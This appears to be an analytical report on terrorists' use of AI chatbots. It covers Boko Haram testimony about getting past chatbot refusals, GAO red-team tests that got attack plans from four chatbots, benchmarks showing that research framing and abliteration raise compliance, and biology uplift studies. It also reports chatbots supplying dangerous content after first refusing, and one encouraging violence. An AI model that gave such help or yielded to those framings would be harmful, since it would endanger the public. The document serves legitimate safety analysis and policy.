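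These replies describe policies and defences, and neither confirm nor dispute what the fighters told Juelich. The companies could perhaps check, since the witnesses described paid subscriptions and repeated use over months, though the group took steps to hide its identity. If a company found the accounts, it could read the questions and answers and see whether the advice on explosives was any good, which the former fighters may not have been able to judge.

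The companies also said that their safeguards had improved a great deal since 2024. Juelich didn't test whether the group's methods would still work. ASIS International calls the companies' claim debatable and cites tests in which researchers got harmful answers from chatbots in 2026. If the witnesses were telling the truth, the study is still good evidence that an organised group could get past the safeguards of 2023 and 2024, even if the newest models refuse far more often.

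### How reliable the testimony is

At least some of the findings, including the most alarming ones, rest on fewer than 27 witnesses. Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly ten of the 27 had discussed the use of AI. That figure appears in the article's section on building bombs, so the number who talked about AI in other contexts could be higher.

News reports make it hard to tell these people apart. AFP attributes the remark about chemicals to a former JAS commander, while Aleke attributes it and several other quotations to a former ISWAP commander. Anyone counting witnesses from press coverage could easily count one man twice or treat two men as one.

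The witnesses may also have mixed what they saw in the camps with what they heard later, because the technology became famous while they were using it. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, was little known outside China until January 2025, after most of the period the testimony covers. It had been available since late 2023, so the group could have used it early, and the one witness with knowledge of 2025 may have been the one who mentioned it. Details like this are still worth checking against the transcripts.

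Former fighters may also have reasons to exaggerate. A man who says he belonged to a secret technical unit sounds more important than one who carried ammunition. Someone who knows that the interviewer studies technology may tell her what he thinks she wants to hear. But they also have a motive to say less, because admitting to work on bombs could bring trouble with the authorities or victims' families.

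No public operational records support the testimony. Chat logs from a captured laptop would show what the group asked and when. Records of its bombs before and after it began using AI might show whether they became more powerful. But any improvement might not be due to AI, because bomb-makers usually improve with practice and ISWAP had other help from Islamic State.

The study is more credible because members of two rival factions independently described training and specialised units, although they may have exchanged stories after leaving. Some details are also embarrassing, and someone inventing a story about how brilliant AI is would be unlikely to include the deaths of 18 riders. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Al Jazeera reported that Tech Against Terrorism had infiltrated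 an online forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to use AI and get round its restrictions. This doesn't confirm the account of someone bringing a projector to a camp in Nigeria, but it makes that account less surprising.

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that both factions used chatbots regularly and organised people to do it. Claims about what they achieved with them are much less certain. According to HSToday, Juelich herself doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

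ASIS International quotes a passage from the paper that seems to go further. According to that passage, a combination of improvements "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", which no single improvement could have made possible. Perhaps Juelich meant that AI was one contribution among several. Otherwise the passage is hard to reconcile with the limits that HSToday reports, and it would need evidence from particular attacks.

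Some former members also said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. Juelich takes this as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical or biological weapons. She describes the group's actual use of AI as conventional, so these accounts are evidence only of what some members wanted. Nobody told her that a chatbot had helped the group build such a weapon.

### An insurgent army and a lone plotter

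Boko Haram had advantages that hardly any suspect in Britain has. It controlled places where people could meet, run computers and set off test explosions without a neighbour calling the police. Its bomb-makers could ask precise questions and notice bad answers. If advice failed, the group could try again, even if several people had died. Much of what it wanted to know, such as how many men to send against a fortified base, would be useless to someone planning a stabbing in London.

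These advantages probably made AI more useful to Boko Haram. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups*, Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves capabilities a group already has. On this view, an experienced insurgent gets more from a chatbot than a beginner because he can use its answers.

But a lone plotter has fewer people to ask, so if he understood the same answer and could get the materials, it could help him more than it helped an ISWAP fighter with experienced comrades. Juelich's interviews can't show which effect is larger, because none of her witnesses was a lone plotter.

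The study is more relevant to plots that Islamic State directs from abroad. ASIS International reports that Islamic State operatives trained ISWAP online as well as in person, and that Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other affiliates. A trainer who can coach a commander in Nigeria over the internet could also coach a supporter in Britain, who would already have electricity, a phone and perhaps a chatbot subscription, and so wouldn't need a solar-powered room. Such a plot would be more like the organised plots of the past, in which someone more experienced advised the British recruits. No witness is reported to have described such coaching in Britain.

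*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will mostly rely on commercial and open-source tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings fit this prediction quite well. Her witnesses described bigger bombs and better raids by a group that had been bombing and raiding for many years, though in a war on that scale, cumulative improvements can still kill a lot of people.

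### Juelich's recommendations

Juelich's article of 2 December 2026 begins with the US Government Accountability Office's finding, two weeks earlier, that chatbots had produced workable attack plans for its investigators. She argues that terrorist groups recognised the value of these systems long before governments saw the danger, and she proposes steps for governments and technology companies.

She had already recommended in July that companies test their safeguards against people who work together, receive coaching and keep trying after a refusal. Tests that give a model one harmful request at a time and count how often it refuses may make the safeguards look stronger than they would be against a trained unit. She also recommended that governments, companies and researchers share evidence sooner, and that governments find out which other groups have received training and what those groups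 could do with more capable models.

The testing proposal follows directly from the interviews and seems sensible even for readers who doubt some of the stories. A company can test whether its chatbot withstands a determined team without knowing exactly how many people were in a room in Nigeria.

Juelich also told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company don't protect society if others don't care, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". This is true of the large chatbot services and is an argument for rules that apply to all of them. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a group with engineers and its own computers might eventually run them without relying on the companies. Meta and DeepSeek had both published the files of major models by the end of 2024. Juelich's witnesses described accounts and subscriptions, which suggests that Boko Haram found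 commercial services more convenient.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, wants a centre where security-cleared officials and representatives of AI companies would share information about threats. She told the same newspaper that a study like Juelich's is "not perfect" alone but could become very valuable alongside secret intelligence and company data. The UK's AITAC, which McCallum announced two months later, partly matches her proposal. However, Constantin's list of participants doesn't include any AI companies, and those companies might hold Boko Haram's chat logs.

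### What makes a drone AI-enabled

McCallum's remark about AI-enabled drones could refer to drones built or repaired with a chatbot's advice, or to drones that use AI in flight. In an ordinary drone attack, a person steers the aircraft by radio while watching video from its camera. A chatbot may have helped that person choose parts or fix a fault, but the drone flies the same way whether the advice came from a chatbot or a friend. In an AI-enabled drone, software does part of the pilot's job.

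It is unclear how sophisticated a drone's software must be to count as "AI-enabled". Even cheap drones have software that keeps them level and brings them back if the signal fails, but most people wouldn't call that AI. Many camera drones can also follow a moving person, which requires software that recognises the same person from one frame to the next. McCallum could accurately have been referring to a consumer drone of this kind.

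Some military drones in the war in Ukraine keep flying towards a target that the pilot has selected, even after jamming has cut the radio link. This matters to police because jamming is one of the main ways to stop a drone. A drone that searched an area and picked its own victims would be a much larger change, and so would a swarm of drones that coordinated their movements.

### Terrorist drone attacks

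Islamic State armed commercial drones in Syria and Iraq and used them for bombing as well as reconnaissance. JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, describes this as having already happened, but discusses AI-enabled targeting and swarms as a growing future risk.

ISWAP later began using armed drones too, having previously used drones for surveillance and reconnaissance. In its first drone attack, it tried to hit an army base in Borno state with four drones carrying grenades, according to ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows*. It used armed drones again in October 2025. ActsSocial presents the first attack as a sign that terrorist groups in the region are adopting digital technologies and "even artificial intelligence", but arming a drone with a grenade doesn't require AI, and four drones aren't a swarm unless something coordinates them.

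The evidence linking ISWAP's drones to AI comes from Juelich's interviews. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that some former members said they had used chatbots to make better armed drones, and that fighters described asking how to improve the explosives that drones carried. These are examples of chatbot advice, not evidence that software chose a target or guided an aircraft to it.

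Ahram Online's *AI-powered terrorism* makes the stronger claim that Boko Haram, Islamic State, Hezbollah and the Houthis of Yemen have built AI into their drones, including to find multiple targets. It cites no particular attack or aircraft. The groups also differ greatly. Iran has supplied Hezbollah and the Houthis with military technology for years, so even a proven case from either of them would be little evidence of what an Islamic State supporter could build at home.

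The table sets out what is publicly known about AI's part in these attacks and in the drone cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Was a drone used in an attack? | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Syria and Iraq | Yes | None |
| ISWAP's attack with four drones in Borno | Attempted | None |
| Former Boko Haram members' accounts | Not tied to a particular attack | Chatbot advice on armed drones and their explosives |
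| Red Fort suspects, India | No, the attacker used a car bomb | One suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to research other weapons and had two drones to adapt |
| Coventry man who designed a drone for Islamic State | No | None mentioned by McCallum |
| Islamic State supporters' chatroom | No | Suggestion that a chatbot could write drone software, with no working code |

None of these cases shows a terrorist using a drone piloted by AI. McCallum may know of a case that is still secret, or he may have been warning about a technology that is spreading from armies to other users. His words fit both explanations equally well.

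The chatroom suggestion connects chatbots with drones that fly themselves. Someone who can't program might ask a chatbot to write the software, and chatbots have become much better at programming since Boko Haram's trainers first used their projector. He would still have to make the software work on a real aircraft and test it where nobody would notice. A lone attacker in Britain would find it much easier to buy a camera drone that already follows people. He wouldn't need a chatbot for that, so the safeguards AI companies put on chatbots wouldn't stop him.

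## Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks

Former Boko Haram fighters said they usually got past a chatbot's refusals eventually, but their prompts and the chatbots' replies aren't public. Researchers can test whether chatbots will give such help by asking for it themselves. In 2026, investigators working for the US Congress spent hours trying to get attack plans from four well-known chatbots, and a London non-profit asked more than 130 models simpler questions.

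For a January 2024 article in the journal CTC Sentinel, the terrorism scholar Gabriel Weimann and his co-authors asked five chatbots for help with things a terrorist might want, including planning and propaganda, and often got it. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are out of date, but researchers still make harmful requests and count how many the chatbots answer.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

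The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a nonpartisan watchdog that carries out investigations for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked it to study the malicious use of AI. GAO published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 61-page report on tests from that spring. Because the tests were covert, the investigators presumably looked like ordinary customers to the companies.

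After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 from usage statistics. These were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's summary. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and gave each platform a random letter from A to D. GAO published the results under those letters.

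The investigators assigned scenarios to platforms at random, so they couldn't pick the scenario in which they expected a platform to do worst. Readers still can't compare the companies, because the investigators tested each platform on only one scenario and readers don't know which letter belongs to which company. GAO also redacted specific results and details of the models to prevent misuse.

All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with commonly known techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

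Journalists then disagreed about how to describe this. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets, traces the disagreement to GAO. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the safeguards "failed", while the written report describes safeguards that activated and investigators who got round them. Both descriptions are fair, because the safeguards activated but didn't stop the investigators.

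The alarm would matter more to a real plotter than to GAO's investigators, who could lose an account and carry on without worrying about a visit from the police. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, although those could concern any kind of crime.

### What GAO meant by "feasible"

GAO called the plans feasible after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO concluded that at least one platform had provided enough information to help someone avoid detection and build a very large bomb. This finding is serious because chatbots can give confident wrong answers, and a plotter who followed one might fail.

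These checks confirmed that the information was sound, but GAO doesn't list a practical trial among them. A bomb squad commander reading a set of instructions may also fill in gaps without noticing, where a beginner would get stuck.

The plans weren't equally complete. GAO says in its summary that the platforms gave specifics such as targets and timing, but according to Bot Mutiny, GAO's table shows that one plan had no timing and another only suggested a season. The first sentence of ABC News' article could make readers think all the platforms planned bombings, though ABC News explains later in the article that only two did.

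GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms put it together into a viable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a claim about uplift, meaning what AI adds to what someone could do without it, and it is less well supported than the rest of the report. GAO's summary doesn't describe a second team that planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so "weeks or months" looks like an estimate of how long such work normally takes. GAO's investigators are professionals who might have been quick with a search engine too.

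They also tested each platform only once, and they warn in their report that the sample was not statistically significant, as The Stochastic Parrot notes. Four successes out of four are still informative, because a team like GAO's that could get a plan from each platform only half the time would succeed with all four in one experiment out of 16. So skilled people with half a day could probably have succeeded fairly often that spring. A single success is much weaker evidence about any one company, since a chatbot that produced a plan in one attempt out of ten would sometimes do so on the first try.

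### The companies' replies to GAO

GAO put its findings to the four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They told the agency that they test their systems continually, keep updating their safeguards and have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. ABC News reported that all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. It didn't report any of them disputing the results. Walsh acknowledged these assurances but said that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

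The improvements are probably real, since the companies had good reason to keep working on this anyway. We don't know how much difference they make, and the obvious way to find out would be for GAO to repeat its tests. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced new limits on 30 October on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons. GAO had finished its report two weeks earlier but hadn't yet released it. It isn't clear whether the tests had anything to do with OpenAI's decision.

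### Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot

GAO put a lot of effort into testing a few chatbots, whereas Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the tally of 30 cases and 70 deaths, asked many models simple questions. It calls its set of questions the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models). Several figures that journalists repeated in July 2026 come from the pilot version, which Tech Against Terrorism announced in a press release on 1 July. *Guardrails Under Test*, by the non-profit's director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot more fully.

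The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and the researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers. They asked each question once, in English, without following up or trying again after a refusal. Each request came in three versions. In one the user said he wanted to cause harm, in another he gave no harmful purpose, and in the third he said he was a researcher.

The models complied with 17 per cent of the openly malicious requests and 42 per cent of those presented as research, even though the technical content was the same. Hadley argues that this gap points to a structural weakness, because most safeguards seem to depend on what users say about their intentions. A chatbot can't check whether someone is a researcher, and a terrorist has reason to lie, but real researchers, including Hadley's staff, ask such questions too.

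The 17 per cent is in some ways the more surprising number, since these users had said they meant harm. Part of it comes from two open-weight models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, a process called abliteration. These two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, and these two complied at about the same rate whatever reason the user gave, the other 25 complied with about 11 per cent of the malicious requests.

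About a third of all the answers (32 per cent, according to DW) gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift". To judge this, the researchers ran automated web searches on the same request, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the chatbot's answer. Presenting the question as research raised the rate at which models complied from 17 to 42 per cent. DW wrongly compares the 42 per cent with the 32 per cent, which counts answers that went beyond a web search, and so makes the effect of the user's stated purpose look much smaller than it was.

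The pilot compared chatbot answers with web search results, which is better than assuming that everything a chatbot says is new. But nobody tried to use the answers or the search results, so the pilot measured the quality of the answers, not what a person could achieve by reading them.

Some of the pilot's more detailed results are still worrying. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what is publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate content that a person could act on. The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent, they began by refusing but then supplied the material, so a researcher who looked only at opening sentences would have counted 72 per cent as refusals.

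Models refused most often when the subject was most obviously dangerous. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about some other weapons, including knives. That gap may not matter much, because a chatbot can do little to help someone carry out a stabbing. The models also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about planning and operational security, meaning how to avoid being noticed. This matters more, because those requests are closer to the reconnaissance that McCallum mentioned. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

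### The best and worst models

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, with MiniMax from China close behind. The two abliterated models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Falcon3 is an open-weight model, and Tech Against Terrorism says that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the ranking. That is true of the models as their developers released them, but a user could alter Falcon3, whereas Claude runs only on computers its provider controls.

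The ranking can separate Claude from an abliterated model, but it is much less reliable for comparing models that finished close together. The 27 models gave nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 each, across 78 combinations (26 kinds of misuse in three versions). That is roughly one answer per combination, so a different answer to a handful of questions could have changed a model's rank.

Hadley describes all the pilot's figures as lower bounds, because real users don't stop after one refusal. GAO's tests support him. Its investigators got a plan from each of the four chatbots, including Claude, which was near the top of the pilot's ranking, though they may have tested a different version. But the pilot's researchers graded only the answers, so they didn't measure the chance that a company would notice a suspicious account and close it, which would make real misuse harder.

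The organisation also has a stake in how people read these results. It funded the pilot, wants AI developers to treat terrorism as a separate category in safety testing, and offers to work with them on it. This doesn't mean its numbers are wrong, but reporting a third of answers as usable and including two models that someone had altered to comply both help its case.

### Three in five models fail

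A much larger version followed in October, four days before McCallum's speech. The researchers put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In some requests, the user began by saying he was a terrorist. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, gives the failure rate as 60 per cent, which is lower than the headline suggests.

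The result depends heavily on what counts as failing. Models received a score out of 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", so a model could score 98 and still fail because of a single answer.

An invented example shows how demanding that is. Suppose a model refuses 99.5 per cent of requests about mass-casualty subjects, and researchers make 200 of them. To pass, it has to refuse every time. If each request is an independent trial, the chance of that is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times:

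$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

A model that refuses 199 out of 200 requests on average has only about a 37 per cent chance of refusing all of a given 200. The table gives the same calculation for other refusal rates.

| Share of requests the model refuses | Average number of slips in 200 requests | Chance of no slips at all |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
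| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Real models' mistakes tend to cluster, because a model with a blind spot on one subject may answer several questions about it and refuse everything else. With the same average refusal rate, clustering would give a model a better chance of refusing every question than the table suggests. Even so, more models will fail as researchers ask more questions. If a future version of the test has twice as many questions, the share of failures could rise even if every model has stayed the same.

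A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to apply such a strict rule, because a terrorist needs only one complete answer and can ask as often as he likes. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives dangerous help once in 200 requests, someone will eventually get it.

The scores are more useful than the pass mark for judging how dangerous a chatbot is, because the pass mark groups a model that gave one unsafe answer with one that answers everything. Kitson reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about three after abliteration. Every abliterated model in the test failed.

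### Counting models and counting users

The figure "three in five AI models" counts each model equally, however few people use it. Suppose researchers test ten models, and the four that pass are popular services with 98 per cent of all users between them, while the six that fail are obscure downloads. The headline failure rate would be 60 per cent, although only 2 per cent of users had one of the models that failed.

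The failure rate also depends on which models are tested. With 130 models, three in five would be 78 failures. If the researchers had added another 30 abliterated models, which would presumably all have failed, the total would have been 108 out of 160, or about 68 per cent, even though no chatbot had become less safe. Kitson and The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) don't give the number of abliterated models in the October test, so readers can't work out the failure rate for ordinary ones.

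Counting users can understate the risk, because a terrorist can choose a model that answers everything if one is easy to find, however few other people use it. The researchers found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A repository is a page with files, and several can hold copies of the same model, so there are probably far fewer than 29,000 different models, but even a few dozen would give a terrorist plenty of choice.

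The organisation recommended independent safety standards, better protection against the removal of safeguards, and limits on distributing modified models. Meta said it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses, The Express Tribune reports. Neither point is very relevant to a copy that someone else has altered. Hugging Face said it moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research.

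In 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots closer to those the public uses. Its report, *Killer Apps*, covers ten popular chatbots in conversations where the user seemed to be a teenager planning violence. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help in more than half of the cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses, while Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged it in seven cases. Not all of the imagined attacks were terrorism, but teenage users match MI5's caseload better than a team of government investigators does.

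The headline results of these tests measure different things, so a reader can't line them up to see whether chatbots are getting safer.

| Test | Models | How the testers asked | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tests, spring 2026 | 4 popular chatbots | Repeated attempts over several hours | All four produced a plan | GAO |
| Pilot benchmark, July 2026 | 27, mostly open-weight | One question, no follow-up | About a third of answers went beyond a web search | Tech Against Terrorism |
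| Full benchmark, October 2026 | More than 130 | Hundreds of requests | Three in five models failed | CBS News |
| *Killer Apps*, 2026 | 10 popular chatbots | As a teenager planning violence | Two refused more than half the time | IBTimes UK |

The July figure of a third is a share of answers, and the October figure of three-fifths is a share of models, so the rise doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

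### From a tester to a terrorist

McCallum said terrorists had tried to use AI, but he did not say whether a program had answered them or whether the answers were any good. The tests show that in 2026 a chatbot could easily have given them good answers. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, and experts confirmed that the information they obtained was sound. The July pilot adds some evidence that answers can go beyond what a web search would find.

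The testers weren't terrorists, though, so the tests could overstate or understate how much help terrorists would get. A frightened or impulsive 17-year-old might give up after one refusal, or write something that gets his account reported. He may never have heard of the techniques that GAO calls common. But GAO stopped after one plan from each platform, while a committed group could keep trying for weeks, as Boko Haram trained people to do, according to its former members.

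There is little public evidence of what happens when real plotters try to use chatbots. The October research found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models tested, except for one extremist chatbot, The Express Tribune reports. This is weak evidence that such groups don't use them, since a person running a model at home leaves few traces. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with help from its model, Claude, according to ABC News. ABC News did not report whether Claude refused to help or the users couldn't make the missiles work.

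Senator Hassan said that what GAO's testers obtained "could be deadly" in the hands of a terrorist who really intended to attack, ABC News reports. The testers had no such intention, and they never had to buy materials without attracting attention, build anything, or keep their nerve for several weeks. A test that ends when the chatbot has produced a plan can't show how many people would carry out the remaining steps.

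The companies have released newer models since GAO's investigators ran the tests, so the results no longer describe the chatbots people are using in December 2026. They are still useful for judging McCallum's statement, because anyone MI5 had caught by October must have used models from the spring and summer or earlier. A plotter who tried one of the four big chatbots in 2026 would have faced much the same safeguards as GAO did.

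A company can improve the safeguards on its chatbot for every user, but it can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Someone who two years ago downloaded an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B (one altered to stop it refusing requests) can still use it, and it will answer the same questions as before.

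## How much AI adds to a terrorist's capability

An attack takes more than good answers from a chatbot, and experts disagree about how much those answers help, though hardly anyone thinks they don't help at all. Some think AI gives unskilled people the patient, personal help that used to require an accomplice. Others think terrorists could usually find the information already and failed for other reasons. Nearly all the experiments that have measured how much AI helps are about biology.

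### The case for a large effect

A chatbot can fit its advice to the person asking, which a manual can't do. Broekaert and Clarke think it "almost certain" that more would-be attackers inspired by Islamic State will seek this kind of help. They also think chatbots could ease a problem described by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who has argued that terrorists must choose between planning and staying hidden because time they spend on one isn't available for the other. If a chatbot did a small group's routine research, its members would have more time for both.

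A chatbot may also suggest things a beginner doesn't know he needs. David Relman, a microbiologist who advises the US government on biosecurity, tested a chatbot for a large AI company. According to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), it offered him tactical ideas he hadn't thought to ask for, and he found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling. A search engine rarely does this, since the user has to know roughly what to look for. But Relman could tell good ideas from bad ones, while a beginner might follow the bad ones too.

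Alexe (2026) argues in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that chatbots can help someone who wants to use a toxin develop a feasible plot faster. She starts from a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts questioned chatbots. Experts know better than most people what to ask, so their results are a poor guide to what a teenager would get.

### From years to hours

A former intelligence chief at the US Department of Homeland Security has warned that AI could shrink attack planning from years to hours, according to the headline of CBN News' *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning* (2026).

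Few plots in Britain take nearly as long to plan as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which took years. Jihad Al-Shamie attacked a Manchester synagogue less than two months after driving to a different site to study it, and a stabbing may need hardly any planning. GAO's investigators got plans from chatbots in under 12 hours, which they compared with weeks or months of ordinary work.

Research also takes up only part of the time in a real plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb plot takes eight weeks of research and 12 weeks of getting materials, building the device and waiting for an opportunity. A chatbot that cut the research to a day would shorten the plot from 20 weeks to just over 12. For the whole plot to take hours, AI would have to remove nearly all the physical work too, or the plotter would have to choose an attack so simple that it wouldn't have taken years without AI.

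Saving eight weeks could still make a plot harder to stop, because MI5 and the police would have less time to notice a purchase, a message or a change in someone's behaviour. AI may well shorten planning, but "years to hours" greatly exaggerates how much time it could save across a whole plot.

### Skill, materials, nerve and secrecy

The computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian argued in a July 2026 paper for CSIS that AI won't transform terrorism overnight. He expects it to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, but also to give counter-terrorism agencies better tools.

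The history of terrorism gives some support to the view that information is not the main obstacle. Specialists distinguish between what people can learn from written instructions and what they can learn only by practice. Broekaert and Clarke give the example of Islamic State's vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria, which became more lethal over several years of trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers were dying. Any written instructions the engineers left were evidently not enough to replace them. The Decoder reported that Boko Haram's riders had advice from AI on jumping a trench and that 18 of them died in training.

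A chatbot also can't buy restricted chemicals, or stop a suspicious shopkeeper from calling the police. Someone planning a murder has to hide it from his family and friends, perhaps for months, and he may lose his nerve. A chatbot that encouraged him might help him keep his nerve, as Replika may have done for Jaswant Singh Chail, but technical advice wouldn't.

Subrahmanian predicts that AI won't produce a new kind of terrorism but will make attacks cheaper, faster and easier, according to a summary of his paper in Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist groups using AI?"). If he is right, some people who would once have given up may go ahead. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst possible attacks worse but only moderately increases the danger from more likely uses, such as help with planning, though small gains can add up over time.

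Some of the argument is about priorities. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported analysts' view that the jihadist movement can no longer carry out anything as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but that advanced technologies now pose an equally dangerous terrorist threat. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) objected to warnings that AI will drive the "next 9/11", arguing that similar talk of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. That may be a fair criticism of some forecasts, but it doesn't apply well to McCallum's statement. He was describing what terrorists are already doing, so investigating this doesn't take attention away from them.

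### What the bioweapons experiments found

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian, in a remark that Constantin quotes, that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". So for now she worries more about states and well-resourced groups than about lone beginners. She said that information is only part of the problem, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers.

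Other experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes assessments of large language models ranging from serious alarm to the view that they are "somewhat similar" to ordinary internet searching. Two experiments published in February 2026 help explain this disagreement.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices who could use several chatbots were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with chatbots beat experts working without AI, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Almost nine in ten participants said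 they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The chatbots often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the chatbots.

Anthropic had found a smaller effect in an internal trial. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, and that Anthropic introduced stricter safety measures as a result.

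Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices do hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent).

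So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the chatbots. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to succeed. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the chatbot group got through. When they combined the results, they estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

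The trial also provides one of the few real measurements of speed. People with chatbots grew cells successfully about six days sooner than the others, but there was no significant difference in time on any other task. Six days is a useful saving in an eight-week trial, but it is far smaller than a reduction from years to hours.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it's easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. As the weeks passed, the people using chatbots became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without chatbots became more convinced that it would have helped. Experts who judge AI's usefulness without watching anyone use it could overestimate it in the same way.

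Together, the two experiments suggest that chatbots in 2025 were much better at helping beginners work out what to do than at helping them do it. GAO's tests were about working out what to do. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the laboratory result may understate what they can do now. But Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, both of which a terrorist would have to get.

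*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper co-written by Antonia Juelich, says AI companies and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts.

Bombs and knives are very different from viruses, so none of these results applies to them directly. A chatbot may add little to the hardest attacks, because they take more than advice, and it adds little to a stabbing. If so, it would help most with attacks of medium difficulty, when the attacker already has most of what he needs.

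### No public experiment on conventional attacks

No published experiment appears to measure how much AI adds to a person's ability to carry out a conventional attack. GAO and Tech Against Terrorism tested the chatbots but did not measure how much better people did with them. ICCT analysed twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported, but it had no comparison group of plotters who attempted the same things without AI.

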